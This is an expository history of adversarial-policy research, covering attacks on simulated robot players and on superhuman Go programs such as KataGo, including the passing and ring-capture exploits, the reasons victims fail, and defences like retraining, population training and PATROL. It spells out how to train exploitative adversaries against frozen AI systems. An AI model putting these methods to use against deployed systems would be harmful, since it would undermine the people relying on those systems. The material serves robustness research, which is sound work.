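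Gleave had not expected this to work. A network with random weights has to beat an already good player before it earns any positive reward, and he thought that would hardly ever happen. He credited a co-author, Michael Dennis, with being stubborn enough to keep trying.

The paper presents this as an attack, of the kind a malicious driver might use on an autonomous car. In slides for a talk about the paper, Gleave and colleagues also argued that adversaries are worth studying even without an outside attacker, because a reinforcement learning algorithm that optimises a reward model is itself an adversary of that model.

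### Results in the four games

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversarial blocker won 86% of its games from the ground, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The runner fell over even though nothing had touched it.

The adversarial goalkeeper also didn't try to block the ball. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) described a goalkeeper that drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, and a striker that dances sideways, stamps, waves an arm and falls over. In the match-up shown in Gleave and colleagues' slides, this goalkeeper won 93% of games, compared with 80% for a normal one.

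In *Sumo Humans*, lying down loses the match at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. The first victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the second and third victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly in *Sumo Ants*.

Later groups got lower win rates from the same method. When Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) reran the attack in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, the adversary still did better than a normal opponent, winning 56% of games in *You Shall Not Pass*, compared with 38% for a normal blocker, and 48% in *Kick and Defend*, compared with 28% for a normal goalkeeper. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% in *You Shall Not Pass*. Gleave and colleagues had only one runner to attack in that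 game, so the choice of victim probably doesn't explain the gap between these figures and their 86%. Part of the gap may exist because they reported the best of five adversaries. The attack can reach 86%, but its usual win rate seems to be lower.

### Ruling out mere unfamiliarity

A player that had only ever faced upright opponents might fail against any opponent that behaved strangely, in which case the adversary would have learned nothing specific in training. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two untrained opponents, one that moved its joints at random and one that did not move them at all.

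Both won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo games. The runner easily beat a blocker that collapsed and twitched at random, even though, as Gleave told Filan, random movement looks quite similar to what the adversary does. The victims failed against particular movements that the adversary had learned in training.

*Kick and Defend* was the exception, because random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of these wins may just be missed shots. A good part of the adversary's 93% win rate in this game therefore needs no special explanation.

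In the next control, Gleave and colleagues tested how the adversary was winning by building a "masked" version of each victim. They left the victim's network unchanged but replaced the opponent's position in its input with fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked runner therefore always saw the blocker standing in its usual starting place, wherever the blocker really was.

The masked runner, which could not see the adversary, won 99% of its games against it. So the adversary had been winning because the sight of it made the runner move badly, not because it physically obstructed the runner. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test in 2021, the runner's win rate against the original attack rose from 48% to 97% once it could no longer see the adversary.

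Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker, however, which does get in the way. The masked runner won only 22% of those games, compared with 53% for the runner that could see. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. But the runner that could see had learned to depend on its view of the opponent, so seeing the adversary made it play worse.

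Bui and colleagues instead hid the victim from the adversary. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the original attack's win rate fell only from 56% to 48%, while a normal blocker's fell from 38% to 1%. So the adversary wins mostly through movements that don't depend on seeing the runner. In *Kick and Defend*, every reported win rate, including the normal goalkeeper's, was the same whether or not the goalkeeper could see the kicker, so we can learn little about adversaries in particular from that game.

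### Why the results show non-transitivity

The table gives the blocker's win rate in each of the four pairings in *You Shall Not Pass*.

| | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The adversary is the better of the two blockers against a runner that can see, but it is the worse one, and nearly useless, against a runner that can't. So skill in this game can't be a single quantity, or the same blocker would do better against both runners.

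The same numbers show a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. The cycle has four members because two blockers cannot play each other. The normal runner beats the normal blocker only 53% of the time, but the reversal in the table does not depend on that result.

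Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because the real sports seem close to transitive, in that a professional footballer reliably beats an amateur. In the interview, Gleave suggested how both could be true, using the example of a perfect player modified to resign when it recognises one particular opponent. That opponent wins even if it is very weak, but nobody else can beat the player. Whether a game has cycles therefore depends on the policies considered as well as the rules. Gleave said he had no good way to measure how non-transitive a game is.

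Self-play is unreliable in cyclic games, so the cycle also helps explain why it had left the weakness in place. Gleave gave two other reasons. First, both sides in self-play keep changing after short bursts of training, so neither gets close to a best response, whereas the adversary trained against one fixed target for 20 million steps. Second, two players trained only against each other can share a weakness that this training doesn't correct. When his group continued training one of the victim's self-play opponents against the fixed victim, it did not improve further. The successful adversaries had started from random weights.

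### Inside the victim's network

To see what the victim's network was doing, Gleave and colleagues recorded its internal activations, 128 numbers per time step, over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They took the activations from games against one normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to them. Such a model describes a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters,

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

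where $h$ is the vector of activations and each cluster $k$ has a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a shape $\Sigma_k$. A high $p(h)$ means that the network is in a state typical of normal play.

The adversaries produced the least likely activations. Other normal opponents produced activations almost as likely as those from fresh games against the first one, except in *Sumo Humans*, where the activations were as unusual as those produced by randomly moving opponents. Randomly moving opponents produced activations only slightly more likely than the adversaries did, but they almost never won outside *Kick and Defend*. An unusual internal state therefore makes a victim lose only if it also leads the network to choose bad movements.

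Nobody knows exactly why the adversaries' movements have this effect. Gleave's best guess was that a kicker learns to adjust its step in response to cues in the goalkeeper's posture, such as the direction it faces, that predict where it will dive. A goalkeeper that takes such a cue to an extreme would then make the kicker adjust its step so much that it loses its balance.

### Humanoid and ant bodies

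If victims fail because of what they see, an adversary that controls more of their input should have more ways to make them fail. The two sumo games allowed a test of this because they differ only in the players' bodies. A humanoid opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's input, compared with 15 for an ant's. As expected, the attack won far fewer games with ants.

But the bodies differ in stability as well as in the number of joints. Gleave acknowledged in the interview that an ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, so it stays upright under commands that would topple a humanoid. Filan suggested pitting an ant adversary against a humanoid victim, which the group had not tried.

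Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the hypothesis in *Simple Push*, a game in which two players move on a flat surface with two landmarks. Only the defender knows which landmark is the target. The aggressor scores by being close to the target while the defender is far from it. The attack found no adversarial policy. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other tokens from a fixed set. The tokens had no effect on movement or score, so a perfect player would ignore them. With a set of 10 tokens the attack still failed, but with 50 or 100 it succeeded. Since the physics had not changed, this is much better evidence than the comparison of ants and humanoids.

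However, the number of inputs doesn't fully explain how vulnerable a victim is. Czempin and Gleave also found adversarial policies in laser tag, the grid game in which Lanctot and colleagues had measured joint-policy correlation, even though its observations are much simpler than a humanoid's. Laser tag victims that differed only in their random starting point ranged from easy to hard to beat.

In *Simple Push* the attack worked well against the aggressor but only weakly against the defender. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this is because the defender already knows which landmark is the target, while the aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender, who can mislead it with false movements. This fits the result with the masked runner, which was safe because it took no information from the adversary.

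### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to train the victim against its adversary. Gleave and colleagues gave the runner in *You Shall Not Pass* another 20 million steps of training. A version trained only against the adversary learned to beat it but forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Another version split its games evenly between the two opponents. The adversary's win rate against this runner dropped from 86% to 11%, but the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. The runner had apparently stopped using some cues that helped against normal blockers but were easy to fake.

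Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runner and attacked it again. A new adversary won 88% of its games against the retrained runner and 76% against the original. Retraining had protected the runner from the earlier adversary, but not from a new one trained the same way.

The new adversary lay flat so that the runner tripped over it, whereas the first had won without contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had removed the purely visual weakness and forced the adversary to interfere physically. That is plausible, but one new adversary is weak evidence that no other posture would confuse the runner.

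Guo and colleagues later retrained victims in five games against a stronger attack of their own. In *StarCraft II*, a strategy video game, a victim retrained against the original attack avoided defeat in 87% of games against that attack but in only 4% against the stronger one. A victim retrained against the stronger attack avoided defeat in 89% of games against that attack and 99% against the original. As Czempin and Gleave point out, Guo and colleagues did not then train a new adversary against the retrained victims, the test that the first defence had failed.

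### Training against many opponents

Czempin and Gleave suspected that retraining fails because the victim meets too few kinds of adversary. So they trained each victim from the start against a population of opponents that also kept learning, then attacked it with new adversaries. They measured how long an adversary had to train before it outscored its victim.

In laser tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outscore victims that had trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as long against a victim that had trained with 80 opponents, but with enough training they still won. Training those 80 opponents also took about 80 times as much computing. Defending the victim was easier in *Simple Push*, where training with two opponents was enough. Even an adversary that trained for twice as long as the victim gained only a small advantage. Czempin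 and Gleave think the number of opponents needed may depend on how many distinct strategies a game allows.

The defence thus made the attack harder but did not prevent it. That can still be useful if the defender controls access, for example by limiting how many games a stranger can play against the system.

One could also alternate attack and retraining indefinitely. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, show that this need not settle down even in very simple games, since each side can keep chasing the other. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium instead, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ satisfies

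$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_2,$$

so no opponent, however strange, can push player 1 below what it earns at the equilibrium. *PATROL* trains several policies per player and comes with a proof that it approaches such a pair. In seven small games with known equilibria, it found all of them, while self-play and its variants mostly did not. In *StarCraft II* and five simulated sports, adversaries won less often against its policies than against self-play policies, although in *Sumo Ants* the difference was within chance.

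The guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which a neural network in a complex game can only approximate, and the worst-case result it guarantees may still be poor. In *You Shall Not Pass*, one side's *PATROL* policy won only 24% of its games against the other side's *PATROL* policy.

### Stronger and less direct attacks

Other groups improved the attack. Standard PPO gives an adversary no information about where a victim is weak, so Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward for making the victim act differently from how it would without the adversary. Bui and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the victim and gave the adversary its predictions of the victim's next move. Their adversaries won 89% of games in *Kick and Defend* and 72% in *Sumo Humans*, compared with 48% and 22% when they reran the original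 attack. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the black-box restriction and let the adversary see the victim's internal state at every step, which made it learn faster and end up stronger.

Guo and colleagues changed the goal in 2021. Many games are not strictly zero-sum, because both players can lose points for a draw or earn points along the way. An adversary that maximises only its own expected reward $V_\alpha$ may then collect points without hurting the victim. They trained it to maximise the difference between its reward and the victim's,

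$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; \big(V_\alpha - V_\nu\big).$$

In a strictly zero-sum game, $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the difference $V_\alpha - V_\nu$ equals $2V_\alpha$, and maximizing it gives the same best policy as maximizing $V_\alpha$ alone. In *StarCraft II*, where players also earn rewards for things like gathering resources, maximizing the difference instead raised the adversary's win rate from 31% to 98%.

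Confusing the victim explains only part of these results. When Guo and colleagues hid their adversary from the *StarCraft II* victim, the victim avoided defeat in only 24% of games, up from 2%. Against the original attack, the same blinding had raised the victim's rate from 64% to 98%. So the stronger adversary probably won many of its games by playing well, or at least well enough to beat a blind opponent. In *Sumo Ants*, their adversary learned to throw itself to the ground before any contact, which makes the match a draw under the original rules. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games, and blinding the victim made no difference, because the adversary was exploiting a loophole in the game rather than a weakness in its opponent. The training process doesn't distinguish between the two, and only the masking test revealed the difference.

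Two later papers study attacks that don't need an opponent flailing in plain view. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) considers an attacker with only partial control of the opposing player and limits how far the game may drift from normal play. In simulated robot sumo, the resulting adversaries won as often as earlier ones but were much harder to spot. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls bystanders that share the environment with the victim, rather than an opponent. The paper found that the defense *PATROL* can stop the attack when one victim faces one adversary in a zero-sum game and the defender knows about the attacker's agent in advance. Most settings with bystanders don't meet these conditions.

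Other research alters the victim's observations directly instead of acting through a shared environment. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a visual model of their surroundings, describes one such method. A learned attacker adds a small disturbance to each observation and receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The victim is again a fixed part of the attacker's environment. But this method assumes the attacker can make changes that another player might be unable to cause, an assumption Gleave and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

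### Were the victims just weak players?

One objection is that the simulated robots are clumsy, so beating them with a trick reveals little about competent players. Gleave partly agreed. The paper had called its victims state of the art, but in the interview he said that his group had not yet attacked anything truly state of the art, and that the robots were good at kicking but would not win the World Cup. The group's slides list two further limits: the group had used a single collection of games, and every victim had trained by self-play.

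Still, clumsiness doesn't explain the results well. The masked runner had the same network as the normal one and reached the line in 99% of its games against the adversary, so it already had the ability to run past. One of the victims had also coped well when the OpenAI team pushed it with random forces. A tester who tried the victims against normal and random opponents would have found little wrong with most of them. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) contrasts this strong average performance with extremely poor worst-case performance, and recommends that developers test safety-critical policies by training an adversary against them. The worst case would be hard to find by hand, because the adversaries do not look like difficult opponents.

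The *StarCraft II* result is weaker evidence than it looks because Guo and colleagues' victim was not especially good to begin with. It won only 46% of its games against regular opponents before retraining and 83% after.

Gleave expected a stronger victim to remain vulnerable if it was only a neural network. He thought a victim that also searched ahead, as the Go program AlphaGo does, would be much harder to fool, because it could evaluate the consequences of a bad move before making it. But *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

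## 2022 to 2023: superhuman Go programs beaten by weak players

Gleave was partly right about search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one opponent that stopped winning once KataGo examined a few dozen positions per move. But a second opponent still won 72% of its games when KataGo examined ten million per move. Both opponents lost to human amateurs.

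### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board, however large it is.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty intersection that only their stones enclose. In these experiments White also got 6.5 points for moving second.

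People usually end a game of Go before capturing every stone they could. The two players then agree which stones are dead (their owner could no longer save them) and remove those stones. Programs normally use the Tromp-Taylor rules instead, which count the board as it stands. Under these rules, a player who leaves a few of the opponent's dead stones uncaptured can lose a large territory, because the empty points around those stones border both colours.

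### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attack began. For each position, its neural network produces two main outputs. The policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can play directly from the policy head, which is called playing without search.

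Normally it also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. In a position $x$ where KataGo is to move, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \hat{\pi}(c \mid x)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(x) - 1}}{1 + N(c)}.$$

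Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average of the value head's estimates for $c$ and everything explored below it, $\hat{\pi}(c \mid x)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $N$ counts the positions in that branch of the tree. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far in the search. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy head but have seldom been tried, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. When the opponent is to move, the search looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo tends to play the move it has explored most.

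Each round counts as one visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches.

KataGo learned through self-play. Its policy head was trained to imitate the search's choices, and its value head to predict the winner. The search uses the same value head to judge the positions it reaches, so it can correct a misjudgement only if it looks far enough ahead to find the consequences on the board.

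Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo without search plays at the level of a top-100 European player or a weak professional. They estimated that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, and that at 512 visits its rating is more than 600 points above the best human's. They derived the higher figures by chaining results between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. This method assumes that strength is transitive, which is reasonable for ordinary opponents but does not hold for the adversaries.

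### Training against a frozen KataGo

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, the attackers could enter any position into KataGo's network and read its outputs, but they couldn't see its weights. This is more access than the attackers of the simulated robots had, but anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has it.

Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding two carefully chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker who can choose the opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. They wanted an adversary that reached positions KataGo played badly through normal play.

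The adversary learned through KataGo's own training method, except that self-play was replaced with victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. Its network learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's tree search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent uses the same one. An adversary that did this against KataGo would predict the wrong replies, so Wang and colleagues changed the search to choose replies with KataGo's policy head whenever KataGo was to move.

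Suppose, for example, that a quiet move gives the adversary a 5% chance of winning, while a trap wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends. A search that assumes KataGo will make the best reply puts the trap's chance of winning at 0% and plays the quiet move. If KataGo's policy head gives the defence a probability of only 10%, the adversary's search puts the trap's chance of winning at 90% and plays the trap.

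This search models KataGo as playing without search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does look ahead. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues used the simpler version for training and for most of their tests.

The adversary's network started with random weights. It was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. At first the adversary lost almost every game, but it could still learn from its losses because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict things such as which player will own each point at the end.

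Wang and colleagues made the early games winnable by training against increasingly strong victims, starting with old versions of the network that KataGo's developers publish. The first adversary started against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and moved to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Each victim was frozen while the adversary trained against it.

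### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary took a small territory in one corner and left the rest of the board to KataGo. It then scattered weak stones across KataGo's area. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could easily have captured most of them and won decisively. Instead, KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary's corner contained no enemy stones and counted in full, while KataGo got no points for the territory it had left unsecured.

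Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of them, and it won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted an average lead of 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that too few similar positions had come up in KataGo's self-play.

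As in the robot experiments, the researchers tested whether any unfamiliar opponent could win. They wrote several simple strategies by hand, including one that plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. Playing White, this strategy won 45% of its games against KataGo without search. An earlier KataGo network without search lost every game to it, and every game to an opponent playing entirely at random. Unfamiliar play in general therefore explains more of KataGo's losses than it did of the runner's in *You Shall Not Pass*. But the simple strategies' wins usually depended on White's 6.5-point bonus, while the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

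A little search by KataGo stopped the passing exploit. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. When the adversary used the more exact search, which correctly predicts a searching KataGo, it still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. At 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo.

### The objection about scoring rules

When the first version of the paper appeared in 2022, some Go players thought the adversary had beaten the scoring system, not KataGo. A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that KataGo plays by human rules and would have won under them. The commenter reasoned that KataGo's developers built it for human users, who would be annoyed if it played on to capture obviously dead stones.

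Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input and had trained under many rule sets. In the experiments, KataGo was set to play by a slightly modified form of Tromp-Taylor, and no rule set was more common in its training. KataGo has optional features for playing in a more human way, including one that encourages it to pass when a game is nearly over, but the team had switched these off.

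This answers the claim that KataGo was playing a different game. It is less convincing evidence that the weakness matters, because KataGo was right that the stones were dead, and a few visits of search would have kept it from passing too early.

The team then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that the opponent could never take, even with unlimited moves in a row. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program, which confirms that it had been winning through the early pass. The patch hardly affected KataGo's general strength, since the patched program won about 46% of its games against the original.

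The patch also created a new weakness. In some standoffs, called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it had to play there. A separate adversary, trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original KataGo.

### A second attack

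Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack, training a new adversary from random weights against the patched KataGo. This curriculum started with a much earlier and weaker network. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network without search, the team increased KataGo's visits, roughly doubling them at each step, up to 131,072 per move.

The new adversary won in a completely different way. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. The team calls it the cyclic adversary. It used 600 visits per move in these tests:

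| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Original | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Original | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Original | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

This adversary also beats the original KataGo, so it isn't merely exploiting the patch. Its wins don't depend on the scoring rules either, because it captures the ring and KataGo would lose these games under human rules too. The last two rows are less precise because each is based on only 50 games. With 36 wins in 50, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

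Training took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. That is far more than the passing exploit needed, but most of it went on running KataGo's search during the training games. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

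### How the adversary captures the ring

A Go expert on the team analyzed one typical game in detail. The adversary played White against the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move. White's first moves were poor, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10.

On move 20, the adversary began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. A good player would call these stones dead. Elsewhere, the adversary mostly played near the edges, which left KataGo in control of the centre. KataGo's stones surrounded the small group and eventually connected into a closed ring.

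According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary began using its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement at move 74. Over the next hundred or so moves, it built a wall around the outside of KataGo's ring. White stones now lay both inside and outside the ring, and the adversary could capture it by filling the ring's remaining liberties.

Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo ignored many of these moves because it was already so strong in that area. Until move 189, it could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Someone who had been playing Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, the adversary closed the trap, and KataGo could not make up for the loss in the remaining 109 moves.

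In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then the game has usually been lost for several moves. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by a different method. It surrounded a large KataGo group with many single stones, which KataGo could have captured, until the group ran out of liberties without KataGo defending it. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. Rings became the adversary's main method at about 270 million steps, but it didn't beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million.

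As the adversary got better at beating the strongest network, it got worse at beating the very early one from the start of its curriculum. Wang and colleagues think the early network defended itself by accident. Like many human beginners, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them saved the threatened group.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu suggested an explanation based on how KataGo's network processes the board. Information about a group, such as its number of liberties, spreads from point to point through the network's layers. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round to its starting point. If the network doesn't track which liberties it has already counted, it will count them again and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

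The team tested whether the ring shape itself matters by changing the colour of a single stone to break the ring. In the positions they chose, this hardly affected the score and did not change the best next move or which groups could survive. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The network's activations for the two boards were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Moving a stone when the ring was already broken had no such effect on those channels.

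This is good evidence that KataGo reacts to closed rings themselves, but the idea that the network counts liberties twice is still a hypothesis.

Closed rings are rare in normal play, so self-play provided few examples to learn from. Gleave's point about self-play partners sharing a weakness may also apply, since the player that could attack a ring also evaluates it as safe and is unlikely to attack it.

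KataGo's developers had already found and fixed other weaknesses by hand. Go programs often misread ladders, which are long zigzag chases that beginners learn early, so KataGo has a separate routine that works them out and passes the answer to the network. Developers can only write such a routine for a weakness they know about. David Wu knew that programs struggled with rings, but neither he nor the attackers knew that an opponent could produce them reliably. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis without discovering this.

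### How much search helps

To test how much more search would help, the Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. He found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. It did so in five of the ten positions with 100,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

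Search therefore makes KataGo harder to exploit, but the adversary adapted to opponents that searched more. In games the earlier version won, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. The average was 8.4 moves for the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. With the longer delay, KataGo has to look further ahead to see the capture, and the number of possible continuations grows rapidly with each extra move.

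The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and let it search each position with one billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so searching more is not a practical fix.

The win rates against a deeply searching KataGo may understate KataGo's weakness, because the adversary's low-compute search modeled KataGo as playing without search. In five of its nine losses at one million visits, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When the team had it simulate some of KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move every time, and in two of them 10 simulated visits were enough.

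### Amateurs beat the adversary

Wang and colleagues could also have achieved a high win rate by training a better Go player than KataGo, but they say they would have hesitated to call that an attack. They therefore tested whether their adversaries could beat other opponents.

A Go novice on the team played both adversaries with each colour and won all four games. The novice beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points. The passing adversary's margins come from *Human games*, a page of game records published by FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the work. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

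The result is another non-transitive cycle. The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the cyclic adversary. This cycle includes a player stronger than any human, which may be surprising because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

The human games were an imperfect test, because the adversary's search still predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network. A correct model of its human opponents might have helped it. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, because the adversaries also did worse against other versions of KataGo. For example, as the passing adversary trained against the strongest network, its win rate against an earlier, weaker one fell to about 22%.

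### Approximate best responses to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues independently developed almost the same attack to estimate exploitability, including a tree search that uses the frozen player's policy to generate that player's replies. Their version also works in games with hidden information, such as poker, by calculating the probability of each possible hand from the frozen player's actions.

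They first tried the method where they knew how much reward a perfect best response would get. It got at least 95% of the achievable reward in most games against players that chose moves at random. This result makes the method more credible as a measuring tool, though a random player is much easier to exploit than a strong one.

In Go, their victims were two versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. Both searched with 800 simulations per move, the equivalent of visits, and they differed only in how their value networks were trained. Version A won 23% of its games against version B, so a developer comparing them in the usual way would have chosen B. But the trained opponent won about 40% of its games against B, the stronger version, and about 20% against A.

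Those win rates came from training directly against the full-strength victim. Timbers and colleagues then used a curriculum that raised the victim's search from 1 simulation to 800, and reported win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. Either way, the first figures greatly underestimated how exploitable the program was. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe, since an attacker trained on a better schedule may still beat it.

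Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. Their own attack provides stronger evidence about superhuman programs because KataGo at ten million visits is far beyond that range. A high win rate against AlphaZero is not enough to establish whether the opponent had found a specific weakness or had simply become a better player. Wang and colleagues also showed how their adversaries won and that amateurs could beat those adversaries.

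### Other programs and a human attacker

If the weakness comes from something common to Go networks, an adversary trained on KataGo should win some games against other programs. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

These rates are low compared with those against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never win such games, and a novice-level player should never win them. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents.

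Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, then learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He sets up a small group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround it. Once KataGo does, he surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside, while keeping enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins him the game. He has to complete the trap before KataGo begins to defend.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on its Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move.

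Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* describes Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. So he was far stronger than the adversary, but not strong enough to beat these programs by ordinary play. Vice also says he used suggestions from another computer program. According to FAR AI, he only studied the adversary's game records beforehand and played without computer help during the games.

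His wins suggest that the adversary's 6.1% win rate greatly understates how vulnerable Leela Zero is. The adversary had tuned its moves to KataGo, whereas Pelrine understood the general idea and could adapt it to each opponent. Other players have since used the idea against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. As with the swapped dialogue simulators of 2005, a test with a new frozen partner can miss a weakness that the new partner shares with the old one.

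An attacker could train on a freely available program and then use what they learn against one they cannot inspect. In December 2022, David Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the retrained networks could beat the original cyclic adversary.

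## 2022 to 2026: attempts to remove the weakness

To repair KataGo, David Wu started a small share of its self-play games from hand-written positions that imitated the cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo then played both sides to the end as usual. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that these games initially made up 0.08% of self-play. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online kept finding other ring positions and Wu added them.

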